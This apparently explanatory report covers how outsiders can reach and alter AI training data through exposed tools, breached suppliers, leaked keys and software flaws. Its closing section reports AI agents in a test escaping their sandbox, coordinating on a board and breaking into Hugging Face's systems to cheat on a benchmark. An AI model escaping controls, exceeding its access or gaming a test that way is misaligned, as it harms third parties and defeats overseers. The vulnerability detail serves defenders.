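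Exposed tools that store credentials for other systems are more worrying for training data because they could take an intruder through the first two stages at once. Censys found 113,926 exposed servers running n8n, a tool that connects databases, cloud drives and AI models and stores the credentials for each. Of the 89% whose version it could identify, 76% had at least one critical flaw. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to outside AI services, also stores keys. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways accepted the example administrator key from the software's documentation. In Wiz's tests, using the example key exposed the keys to AI services and could lead to cloud permissions.

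Some exposed tools contain the data itself. A security researcher told 404 Media that thousands of machine learning tools were open to strangers, and that the exposed material could include training datasets and raw data (*Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone on the Internet*). None of these counts measures how many of the services would let a stranger change a training record.

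### Breaking in through a data supplier

A company can secure its own network and still receive altered records from a supplier. An intruder at the supplier goes through the same four stages, and the altered records reach the buyer in the next delivery if the buyer accepts it as usual. Most of the traces stay in the supplier's logs, while the buyer's logs show a routine upload from the correct account. A supplier may also serve several AI developers, so one break-in could affect several models.

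Intruders broke into a supplier of this kind, Mercor, in 2026. The startup recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported on 2 April that the company had confirmed a breach. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by an attack on LiteLLM.

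The intruders in that attack gained their foothold through a software update. A group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a library that developers typically download millions of times a day. The code collected credentials from the machines that ran it. LiteLLM's defenders removed it within hours, but by then it had reached many companies. A popular library can give intruders a foothold in thousands of networks that have no exposed services, whereas an exposed dashboard lets them into one cluster.

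Lapsus$, an extortion gang, later claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. According to unconfirmed reports, the breach may also have exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Nolan wrote that it was unclear how the gang had obtained the data, and Mercor did not answer specific questions about the claims.

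Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and a class action covering more than 40,000 people followed, as The Next Web reported in *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

These accounts describe theft and do not report that anyone altered training data. Whether the intruders could have altered it depends on the permissions their credentials had, which Mercor has not made public.

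The attackers' known motives also suggest theft. MITRE ATT&CK's *TeamPCP* (2026) describes a financially motivated group that uses extortion and partners with ransomware gangs. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded in August 2026 that TeamPCP had also run ShadowRay 2.0. Part of their evidence was an internet address that received connections from captured Ray clusters and was also used to log in to the GitLab accounts hosting the campaign's programs. They could not determine whether the groups behind the older activity were the same people under another name or close collaborators. If the attribution is right, attackers with the same financial motive reached both Ray clusters and a major data supplier's network within about six months. Australian police arrested two alleged TeamPCP members that August, according to CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026).

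Dataset hosting sites are suppliers too, and one of them, Hugging Face, had an intrusion in 2026. Customers of a breached supplier may have trained models on data delivered while the intruder had access, and they can only tell from the supplier's logs whether someone changed the data before delivery.

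## How do leaked keys and wrong permissions open a store?

An outsider with a valid credential does not need to break in. Suppose the appliance company's data engineer creates a signed link to share a few sample conversations with a university, and prints it in a public guide. The link should only allow downloads from one folder, but the engineer has given it full control of the whole bucket. Anyone who reads the guide can now replace the curated snapshot.

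The storage service checks that the link's signature is genuine and that the link permits the requested operation, but it cannot check whether the engineer meant to permit it. The software is working correctly, so there is no flaw to repair, and the exposure lasts until the link expires or somebody cancels it.

Outsiders can gain write access to a store when someone gives a key more rights than its task needs and the key leaks. Each mistake does less harm alone. A leaked key that can only read public files gives nothing away, and outsiders can't use an overly powerful key while it stays secret.

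In the bucket's access log, an upload through the engineer's link would look as legitimate as a write from a stolen account. The outsider never entered the company's network, so there would be no strange login or unexpected job beforehand. The link does not identify the person using it, so the outsider and the university look alike. For Microsoft's cloud storage, the security company Trend Micro explains that access logs can show the requester's internet address, the link's permissions and a hash that distinguishes one link from another. Customers have to turn this logging on, and it can be expensive. Even with logging on, an unfamiliar address might not raise suspicion, because the engineer made the link for people outside the company.

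### Microsoft's storage link

Microsoft's AI researchers made almost the same mistake. On 20 July 2020 one of them published a storage link on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The link was part of a project offering free image-recognition models, and the instructions told readers to download a model through the link and load it into their own training code. Almost three years later, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, who were scanning the internet for exposed storage, found that the link gave access to far more than the models, as they described in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*.

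The link contained a shared access signature (SAS), Microsoft's version of the signed link. Whoever creates a SAS chooses three main settings, and all three were wrong in this one.

| Setting | What readers needed | What the link granted |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: which files the link can reach | The published models | Every file in the storage account |
| Permitted operations: reading, writing, listing or deleting | Reading | Full control, including overwriting and deleting |
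| Expiry: when the link stops working | A limited period | Access until 6 October 2051 |

The link was originally set to expire on 5 October 2021. The day after that date, somebody extended it by 30 years. Microsoft now recommends that such links last an hour or less, but a download link in a public guide has to work for much longer, which tempts people to choose a distant expiry date.

Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023 and Microsoft cancelled it two days later. By then it had been public for two years and eleven months.

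Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data. Wiz found backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. An outsider could have tried those passwords and keys on other systems. Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the link had exposed the backups and messages, and said the two employees had since left. It also said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

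Microsoft and Wiz disagree about how much the SAS feature is to blame. Microsoft said that neither the feature nor its storage service had a security flaw, and that customers must create and manage these links properly, like any other secret. Wiz argued that the design makes proper management very hard. The creator's own computer signs the link, so Microsoft's cloud keeps no record of it and administrators have no list of the links in circulation. The storage still appeared private in the account's settings. To cancel a link of this type, the owner has to replace the key that signed it, which also cancels every other link signed with that key. Microsoft pointed out that customers can avoid this by tying links to a stored policy, which they can withdraw without replacing the key. Both arguments are reasonable, since the feature worked as configured but an administrator who had never heard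 of the link had little chance of finding it.

Microsoft also regularly scans its own public code on GitHub for leaked secrets. The scanner flagged this link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. After Wiz's report, Microsoft fixed the cause of that error and extended GitHub's detection to cover any SAS link with excessive permissions or an expiry date too far in the future.

The link allowed outsiders to overwrite files. Wiz was most concerned about the models, because their file format can run code when opened. A replaced model could have infected the computer of anyone who downloaded and opened it. Wiz researcher Shir Tamari told TechTarget that "practically anyone" could have discovered and exploited the exposure.

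Neither company reports evidence that anyone overwrote a file. But in its account, Microsoft does not mention comparing the files with older copies or say how much of the three years its logs covered. The lack of reported changes is therefore weak evidence that nobody made any.

It is also unclear how much training data the storage account held. Wiz's summary says the team was publishing "open-source training data", but its detailed write-up describes only models and private files. Wiz proposed keeping files meant for outsiders in a separate storage account. This would have protected the private backups, but anyone with a full-control link to the separate account could still have changed the published files.

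In 2023, Trend Micro found two more Microsoft links of this kind, both of which gave permission to read, write, delete and list files. They led to storage that distributed PC Manager, a maintenance program for Windows, and one had been public since November 2022. One installation method checked each download against a published hash and would have warned users about an altered file, but they could have ignored the warning. Microsoft first replaced the links with read-only ones and later stopped using them.

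### Lasso Security's search for leaked tokens

A dataset hosting site has the same problem when its users leak their access tokens. On Hugging Face, a token with the general "write" role can change every repository its owner can change. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, this includes repositories that belong to the owner's organisations. A token that an employee creates to upload one test file may therefore give write access to all of the employer's datasets.

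In November 2023, researchers at Lasso Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, looked for such publicly exposed tokens by searching GitHub and Hugging Face for text in the format of a token (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). They then used a Hugging Face service that identifies a token's owner to check which tokens still worked, what they permitted and which organisations their owners belonged to.

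Researchers found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave them access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these tokens, 655 had write permission, including 77 that could write to an organisation's repositories. The researchers had full access to the repositories of Meta's Llama 2 and of two widely used open models, Bloom and Pythia. To confirm their access, they created a model repository called "test" in Meta's organisation.

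The tokens in the study gave write access to 14 datasets that users downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month. An outsider with one of those tokens could have changed data used by many developers at once. Lanyado does not report altering any of the datasets or finding that anyone else had.

Lasso notified the owners, and many of them, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware, cancelled their tokens the same day. Lasso had also found that an older type of token, which belonged to a whole organisation, could still read private models even though Hugging Face had announced that it was retiring these tokens. Hugging Face fixed this.

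### What has changed since 2023

Hugging Face made larger changes in May 2024, after it detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its app-hosting service, and suspected that somebody had reached some of the secrets stored there. The company said in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) that it had removed organisation tokens, improved its ability to find and cancel leaked tokens, and made fine-grained tokens the default. Owners can limit fine-grained tokens to particular repositories, which reduces the damage if one leaks.

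Hugging Face planned to retire its older read and write tokens "in the near future", but its current documentation still lists them. According to *Tokens Management*, organisations on paid plans can refuse the older tokens or require an administrator to approve each fine-grained token. By default, organisations accept both kinds without approval.

Leaked tokens are now easier to cancel. Anyone who finds one can submit it to Hugging Face, which disables it immediately and emails the owner. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the site also checks every upload for secrets and emails the user if it finds one that works. For organisations on its Enterprise plan, the site automatically cancels any Hugging Face token that appears in a public repository.

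These measures have not ended the leaks. In 2026 the company Truffle Security scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face, about 7.6 petabytes of files. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports 787 Hugging Face tokens that still worked. Of these, 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. The total is lower than Lasso's, but Lasso searched for tokens in different places, so the two figures do not show whether leaks have become rarer.

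Truffle could trace most of the tokens. About 700 came from material, such as public code, that somebody had copied into a dataset from elsewhere. Another 63 belonged to people who had accidentally published their own. One of them administered several organisations that produce pretraining data, and had left a write token in one of their datasets. Anyone who downloaded that dataset and noticed the token could have changed the original.

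Tokens also leak through apps. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined AI apps on several hosting sites and found 3,418 different leaked credentials in 4,846 of the apps. Most were in the apps' source code on Hugging Face, even though the site scans for secrets. The credentials included keys to cloud services and 125 Hugging Face tokens.

### Why old keys keep working

A leaked key still works after it is deleted from a web page, so anyone who copied it can use it until its owner or the company that issued it cancels it. Ayrey writes that many owners never act on the warnings they receive, which is a large part of why so many of the keys in public datasets still worked.

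Leaked keys can keep working for years. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) examined a copy of 224 million GitHub repositories assembled for training language models. In July 2026, 543,699 of the credentials in that copy still worked. Half of them had been public for at least 784 days, judging by when their files last changed. A key exposed for that long would have worked through about 25 of the appliance company's monthly retrainings.

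GitHub blocks uploads that contain certain types of secret, and Truffle found that this roughly halves the rate at which those types reach public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials were types that GitHub does not block by default, including 51,067 login strings for MongoDB, a widely used database program. GitHub also passes many leaked keys on to the companies that issued them, but does not require those companies to cancel them.

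In August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked keys to Amazon's cloud and found that 88% still worked. According to its report *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, 768 of them gave full control of a company's account. Anyone holding one of those 768 keys could normally change any bucket in the account, including one with training data. The 88% does not apply to all leaked keys, because Truffle retested only keys that had worked when it first found them, which excludes keys that their owners cancelled quickly.

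AI companies leak keys too. In November 2025, Wiz's *Exposure Report* found that almost two thirds of the companies it examined from Forbes's list of 50 leading private AI firms had leaked working secrets on GitHub. One company's Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models, and other keys exposed the training data behind many private models. Wiz does not say whether any of those keys could also change the data. None of these scans counted the leaked keys that could write to a training data store, so their totals don't measure the danger to training data.

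### DeepSeek's open database and Scale AI's documents

Two exposures in 2025 gave outsiders access without any stolen or leaked key. In the first, in January, Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek open to the internet with no password. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz's researchers found it "within minutes" of starting to look. Anyone could send the database commands from a web browser.

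According to Wiz, the database gave visitors full control over its operations. One table held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January 2025, which included users' conversations, secret keys and technical details of DeepSeek's services. The researchers did little more than look at the database's contents, to avoid intruding further, and did not report changing any records. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after they reported it.

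These records were operational logs. Wiz does not describe them as training data or say whether DeepSeek later used them for training. If DeepSeek did select training conversations from them, as the appliance company does with its ticket database, an outsider could have added false conversations or deleted real ones before the data pipeline collected them. The secret keys might also have given access to other systems, which could have mattered more for training data than the logs.

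The second exposure was at Scale AI, a company that hires contractors to label and write training data. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale had managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* says that anyone with a link could open the files, some of them marked confidential, and that some were also editable.

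TechRepublic calls the files "confidential AI training materials", but describes them as project management documents. A model doesn't learn from such documents directly, as it does from the records in a training data store. An outsider who edited one could still have affected the data if it told contractors how to do their work. For example, if a guide told them to mark short answers as helpful, an outsider could reverse the rule, and contractors who followed the new version would produce wrong labels through their own authorised accounts. The labels would pass any check on who made them, although a reviewer who knew the original rule might notice the change.

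An outsider with full control of DeepSeek's database could have made exact changes to individual records, but those records may never have reached a model. Scale's documents were closer to the production of training data, but an edit would have affected that data only if contractors read and followed it. Neither Wiz nor TechRepublic reports that an outsider altered anything.

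## Which software flaws let outsiders write to training data?

A software flaw can let an outsider write to a data store even when its owner has made no mistake. The appliance company could keep every key secret and give each identity only the access it needs, but an outsider might still change the curated snapshot if a program fails to enforce those limits. The company usually cannot repair the program itself, so it has to wait for the developer's fix and then install it.

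These flaws are plain errors in a security check, unlike Ray's missing login, which Anyscale defended as a design choice. They fall into five classes, depending on which check fails. A storage server can check a permission incorrectly; a labelling tool or experiment tracker can save a file in the wrong folder; a worker can run code hidden in a data file; a cloud service can fail to isolate its customers from one another; and a program can save data in a bucket without checking who owns the bucket.

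### Faulty permission checks in storage servers

A storage server should carry out a request only if a policy allows it. Many policies list only what an identity may do, so a server that refuses only explicitly forbidden requests would allow everything those policies leave out.

Until October 2025, MinIO, object storage software that companies can run on their own machines, had a flaw that let people with restricted accounts bypass the restrictions. A MinIO user can create a service account that inherits the user's permissions, then attach a policy that narrows them. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62506 Detail*, when someone used a restricted account to create another service account for the same user, the server checked only that the policy did not deny the request. The new account had all of the user's permissions, so its holder could create, change or delete files that the restricted account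 could not.

Suppose the appliance company keeps its snapshot in MinIO, and the data engineer creates a read-only key for the quality dashboard under their own account. An outsider who stole that key could have used the flaw to gain the engineer's write access. The company had followed the rule of least privilege, but the software failed to enforce the key's read-only restriction.

MITRE's *MinIO vulnerable to privilege escalation via session policy bypass* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10. MinIO should check whether the session policy allows the action. The flaw affected every version before the release of 15 October 2025, which fixed it. The public catalogue listed the flaw the next day.

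### File-path errors in labelling tools and experiment trackers

Labelling tools and experiment trackers accept files from users and save them in a designated folder. The user often supplies part of the file's path, which can include an instruction to move up to a parent folder. The program should therefore work out the final location and refuse the request if it is outside the permitted folder. Without this check, the program has a flaw called path traversal, which lets a user write wherever the program can.

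CVAT, an open-source tool for labelling images and video, had such a flaw in versions 2.4.0 to 2.48.1. According to *CVE-2025-64485* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, anyone with the ordinary "User" role could create files at the top level of a shared disk attached to the tool, or overwrite existing files. The flaw was published on 8 November 2025 and is fixed in version 2.49.0. In an affected version, an intruder with a labelling contractor's account, who would normally control only the labels, could also have replaced images on the shared disk.

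MLflow, a platform that records machine learning experiments and stores the resulting models, has had several flaws in how it handles file paths. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1662* (2026) describes one, fixed in version 2.9.2, that let a user write any file anywhere the server could write.

Two later MLflow flaws went further and let outsiders run code. The first, an error in handling model files, affected versions before 3.0.0 and became public on 29 October 2025, according to Snyk's *Directory Traversal Affecting mlflow package* (2025). Tenable's *CVE-2025-11201* (2025) rates it critical and notes that an attacker needed no login. The second involved artifacts, the files an experiment produces, and also required no login, according to Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026021707* (2026)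 explains that an attacker could run code by uploading arbitrary files. A misplaced file can lead to code execution if the machine later runs it as part of a program.

In both cases the attacker's code ran with the permissions of MLflow's service account, so it could alter training data only if that account had write access to it. The two errors were in different functions, so fixing the path check in one did not protect the other.

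### Data files that run code

Processing workers have to open files from outside the company. They should treat each file purely as data, but some formats let a file specify which software components should interpret it. The program that reads such a file should accept only components from a short trusted list.

Apache Parquet is a common format for large tables. Every Parquet file contains a schema that describes its columns, and one module of the Java version could load components named in that schema. Apache, the foundation that maintains the format, disclosed in April 2025 that attackers could use a crafted schema to run arbitrary code in versions up to 1.15.0. Version 1.15.1 restricted the module to a list of trusted components, but the default list was still too broad, and version 1.15.2 fixed this. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-30065* (2025) gives the original flaw the maximum severity score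 of 10.0.

The flaw was less dangerous in practice than this score suggests. Apache explains that only two of the module's three ways of reading a file were vulnerable. F5 Labs, the research arm of a network security company, found the flaw hard to trigger and of "limited utility to attackers". An attacker could only start existing components, and needed one with a harmful side effect. But F5 warned, according to SC Media, that systems importing Parquet files from external sources could still be at risk. Many data pipelines import such files when they take in purchased or public datasets. Flaws in dataset processing also contributed to the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

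If an attack of this kind succeeded against the appliance company, the outsider's code would run on a processing worker and could write to every store the workers use.

### Weak separation between cloud customers

Many AI cloud services run different customers' jobs on the same cluster. Training a model means running the customer's own program, so the provider has to assume that any job might be hostile. It should restrict what each job can reach over the network and also require a credential for access to storage. If the provider relies on the network restriction alone, a customer who gets around it can reach everyone's data.

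Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how the company's researchers gained write access to customers' training data in SAP AI Core, a service in which companies train and run models on machines that SAP manages. The researchers started as an ordinary customer with basic permissions. The service blocked most of the risky settings they tried on their job but allowed two, which let the job escape its network restrictions. They then found six shared file systems that held code and training datasets in folders sorted by customer. Anyone who could connect to these file systems over the network could read and edit the files.

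Wiz's researchers also found an administrative service with no login and used it to take control of the whole cluster. According to Wiz, an intruder with this control could "taint AI data" and steal the keys that customers had given SAP for their own cloud storage. If one of those keys allowed writing, the intruder could then have changed files in that customer's storage.

Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first one and replaced the exposed keys on 16 February, but twelve days later Wiz got around the fix with two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the flaws by 15 May. Wiz says its research compromised no customer data. SAP runs the service itself, so customers had no version to check or install. Wiz's account includes no severity score. Wiz argues that stronger protection on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

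### Storage names that an outsider can claim first

Some programs that save data in a storage bucket check that a bucket with the expected name exists, but not that it belongs to the right account. This is risky in Amazon's S3, where bucket names have traditionally been unique across all customers. If a program builds the name from predictable parts, an outsider can create the bucket before the customer does. The program then saves the customer's data in the outsider's bucket. As the bucket's owner, the outsider can change the data without a stolen key.

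In February 2024, researchers at Aqua Security, a cloud security company, reported flaws of this kind in six AWS services. Their report, *Bucket Monopoly*, is named after a technique for claiming a customer's likely bucket names in every region at once. The affected service closest to training data was SageMaker Canvas, which business analysts use to train models without writing code. If an outsider had claimed the bucket name, then when an analyst created a dataset or imported data, SageMaker would save the data in the outsider's bucket and later read it back. The outsider could alter the data in between. The attack worked only if the customer had not yet used the service in that region, because otherwise the customer already owned the name.

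AWS confirmed on 25 March 2024 that it had fixed SageMaker, and it had repaired four of the other services by 26 June. The sixth was already closing to new customers. If an expected name is taken, the repaired services add a random or sequential number or ask the customer to choose another name. An AWS spokesperson told TechTarget (*Researchers unveil AWS vulnerabilities, 'shadow resource' vector*) that customers did not need to do anything. AWS told Aqua that it was investigating whether anyone had used the flaws and would contact affected customers.

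EMR, AWS's data-processing service, already had a partial defence. When AWS created the permissions for EMR, it included a check that the bucket belonged to the customer. But AWS left this check out of the permissions it suggested to customers who wrote their own.

The same class of flaw appeared in Google's cloud two years later. NVD's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail*, published on 20 February 2026, describes predictable bucket names in Vertex AI Experiments that could let an outsider steal or poison another customer's models. The flaw affected versions from 1.21.0 up to but not including 1.133.0. Google patched it, and customers did not need to act.

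In March 2026, AWS introduced bucket names that are reserved for one account. heise's *AWS S3* reported that this ends the practice for new buckets, but customers have to opt in, and existing buckets keep their old names. Once a customer deletes an old bucket, anyone can claim its name, so AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* says the safest approach is to keep the empty bucket indefinitely. If the appliance company deleted a bucket while its training job still read from that name, an outsider could claim the name and supply the next month's data.

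### Immediate access and borrowed access

Some of these flaws let an outsider write to stored data immediately. The CVAT flaw let an ordinary user overwrite files, and anyone who reached SAP's shared disks could edit the data on them. The MinIO flaw required an extra request to create the new account, but the outsider could do this without running code on the company's machines. In the SageMaker case, the customer's own service sent the data to the outsider.

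With other flaws, the outsider first runs code on a machine, then uses that machine's identity to write to the store. The Parquet flaw and the two later MLflow flaws work this way, as did the takeover of SAP's cluster.

An outsider who takes the two-step route gets only the access that the machine already has. If MLflow's service account cannot write to the snapshot, an outsider running code on the MLflow server still has to find another credential or move to another machine. Careful permissions therefore limit the damage from these flaws, but they helped much less against the MinIO flaw, which removed the restrictions.

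The two routes also leave different traces. Running code on a worker may start an unfamiliar program or open an unusual connection, which monitoring software could detect. An overwritten file in CVAT might look like a routine import. In the SageMaker case, the outsider would edit the data in a bucket outside the customer's account, so the customer's storage logs would not show the edit.

Besides editing files, an outsider who controls a worker could alter conversations in the worker's memory before it saves them. The store's log would then show only the usual nightly write. The outsider could also change the cleaning program so that it altered every later batch without another intrusion.

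### Why a severity score does not measure the danger to data

Severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. The score combines how easily an attacker can use the flaw with whether the attacker can then read data (confidentiality), change it (integrity) or make it unavailable (availability). Because one number covers all three effects, a flaw can score highly without letting an attacker change any data.

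Label Studio, another open-source labelling tool, had the same kind of path error in versions of its software development kit before 1.0.10. NVD's *CVE-2025-25295 Detail* explains that an attacker could make the tool read files from elsewhere on the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1506* (2026) scores the flaw at 8.7 and rates its effect on integrity as none. The CVAT flaw, which let users overwrite files, scored only 5.3.

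| Flaw | Severity | What it allowed an outsider to do to stored data |
|---|---|---|
| CVAT path error | 5.3 | Overwrite files on the attached shared disk |
| MinIO permission check | 8.1 | Create, change or delete files beyond the account's limits |
| Label Studio path error | 8.7 | Nothing, because it only exposed files to reading |
| Parquet code execution | 10.0 | Nothing directly, but code on a worker could use the worker's access |

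MinIO's score uses an older version of CVSS than the other three, so small differences between the scores mean little. Tenable's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026), for example, lists the Vertex AI flaw at 7.5, 9.8 and 7.7 under three successive CVSS versions.

The CVAT flaw scored so low because its assessors rated the effect on integrity as "low" and found no effect on any other system (vuln.today, *CVE-2025-64485*, 2025). That may be fair for a typical file server, but a model trained on the altered images is another system. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a few hundred records can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, so a small change to the files can have a much larger effect once a model is trained on them.

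CVSS lets owners adjust a score according to how much integrity matters in their systems. The published CVAT score leaves this setting blank because the assessors could not know who kept training data on the disk. A company that installs updates in order of published scores would therefore repair Label Studio before CVAT. It would do better to first identify which programs can write to a training data store, then raise the priority of any flaw in them.

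The Parquet flaw's severity score of 10.0 reflected the worst case, but few owners could judge from it whether their own workers used one of the exposed ways of reading files. F5 Labs released a tool that creates a harmless test file, which owners could use to check.

### The interval between a fix and its installation

When SAP or AWS repairs a service it runs, all customers get the fix without installing anything. They remain exposed only until the provider finishes the repair, which took 38 days from the first report for SageMaker and 111 days for all the SAP flaws. During that time, customers and most attackers usually don't know about the flaw.

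Companies often run their own copies of MinIO, MLflow and CVAT, so they have to install updates themselves. A researcher reported the artifact flaw in MLflow on 31 July 2025, and Zero Day Initiative published its advisory on 13 February 2026. From that day, anyone could learn of the flaw, but only companies that had installed the update were protected. Installation takes time because an engineer has to test the new version and restart the program without interrupting a long job.

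A flawed library can also be part of another product. In *Is there any official statement on CVE-2025-30065 (Apache Parquet vulnerability)*, Villegas Pasco (2025) asked Microsoft on 9 May 2025 whether its data services were affected, more than five weeks after the Parquet flaw became public. The customer had observed from files those services produced that they used Parquet 1.13.1, a vulnerable version, but this does not establish that they used the faulty module in an exposed way. A customer in that position cannot update the library and may struggle to learn whether the flaw affects them. Incomplete fixes also prolong exposure. Companies that promptly installed Parquet 1.15.1 still had to change a setting or update again.

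Attackers often move faster than this. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, an annual report on intrusions, estimates that attackers first exploited a flaw seven days before its patch was released, on average. This average excludes the many flaws that nobody exploits. Rapid7, a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed flaws with scores of 7 or more that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The CVAT flaw scores below 7, so this count would have excluded it even if somebody had used it.

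AI shortens the interval further because it can compare a program's code before and after an update to find the flaw that was repaired, which used to take a skilled person. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes an attacker's system that Google found on an exposed server in 2026. The system continuously compared successive versions of popular web applications, drafted an attack when it found a likely flaw, and ran the attack without human involvement. Google had not previously seen a fully autonomous system like this used against real targets. Data about the victims suggested that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Riley reports no machine learning tools among the targets, but the method would suit MLflow and CVAT because their code is public.

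The attacks on PaperCut's print management software show how little time defenders may have. Attackers were already using two flaws in the software in late August 2026, before a fix was available. Security researchers used language models to build working attacks within a day of the flaws being disclosed. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on language models hit hundreds of organisations. At one organisation, the intruders gained administrator control of the network within minutes.

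An AI agent may not need the patch to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose agents found a flaw before the public fix, from only a rough idea of what it concerned. Open-source projects normally keep a flaw secret until a repair is ready, but maintainers have to discuss it with somebody in order to fix it. If a rumour is enough to find the flaw, this secrecy becomes less reliable.

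Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a large campaign, using attack code that Google believes was written with the help of AI. Google discovered the plan and may have prevented the campaign. According to Riley, attackers' autonomous systems are easier to detect for now because they leave conspicuous traces.

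But finding more flaws also gives defenders more updates to install. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that flaws AI discovers are also more likely to let an outsider run code remotely. For training data, this probably means more two-step flaws, which makes each worker's permissions more important. A developer with AI can find and fix a flaw in a day, but the appliance company benefits only once it installs the fix, while an attacker can use the information immediately.

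Installing the update does not restore data that was changed earlier. If an outsider used the CVAT flaw to replace images in October, installing version 2.49.0 in November would have closed the flaw but left the replaced images on the disk for the next training run.

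## What happened in the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, AI agents entered Hugging Face's production systems by uploading a dataset that its processing workers handled unsafely. The agents came from an internal test at the AI developer OpenAI, and no person directed their individual steps. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. The intrusion is the best-documented one through a dataset pipeline, because both companies published detailed accounts and Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

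OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off the filters that normally block such work in order to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity in the incident came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part came from the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review by two members of an AI evaluation group and a contractor, also describes agents coordinating a hack on this board over several days.

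The agents apparently inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the tasks. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. On 8 July the agents got around the controls that kept their test environment off the internet.

### From an uploaded dataset to administrator rights

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens exposed in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts behind them had write access to the site, then shared the tokens on the message board. The agents could therefore have changed some users' repositories before they broke into any of Hugging Face's own systems.

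At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a crafted dataset. Hugging Face's automated workers open uploaded datasets so that the site can return their first rows. Some data formats let a file give the location of its contents instead of containing them, and this dataset gave locations on the worker itself. The worker read its own files and returned them as if they were rows of data. This class of flaw is called local file disclosure. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, explains that Hugging Face checked which remote addresses a dataset could refer to but did not check local files.

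Three minutes after the upload, the agents had the worker's settings, which contained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. They had not yet run any code on the worker. Agents in other test runs repeated the technique. OpenAI describes a separate flaw that made a worker return a small part of its memory.

The agents first ran code on a worker at 16:07 that day, through a flaw called template injection. A template is text with gaps for a program to fill in, sometimes by calculating expressions written in the template. The worker treated part of the dataset's configuration as a template and evaluated what the agents had written there. As with a crafted Parquet file, the author of a data file gained control of the machine that read it. The agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers.

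These workers had far more access than they needed to open a dataset. They could contact the cloud's metadata service, which issues temporary credentials to machines, so an intruder on a worker could use the credentials of the machine that hosted it. A worker's service account could also read a credential for the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face used the same credential for several clusters, and a setup error had given that credential administrator rights on them. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters.

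The agents took more credentials from the clusters, including those for the company's private network, cloud accounts, messaging platform and source code. They used a stolen signing key to forge identity tokens that Hugging Face's storage accepted, and with one of these they downloaded a private 731-megabyte benchmark file from a user's account. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys, but that the agents still read one stored secret containing 136 keys.

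### Timing and detection

The recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about four and a half days. For the first two days, the agents were outside Hugging Face, where they took over an unsecured program running on a cloud service, used it as a base and looked for credentials. They were then inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, from early on 11 July until the company cut their network access.

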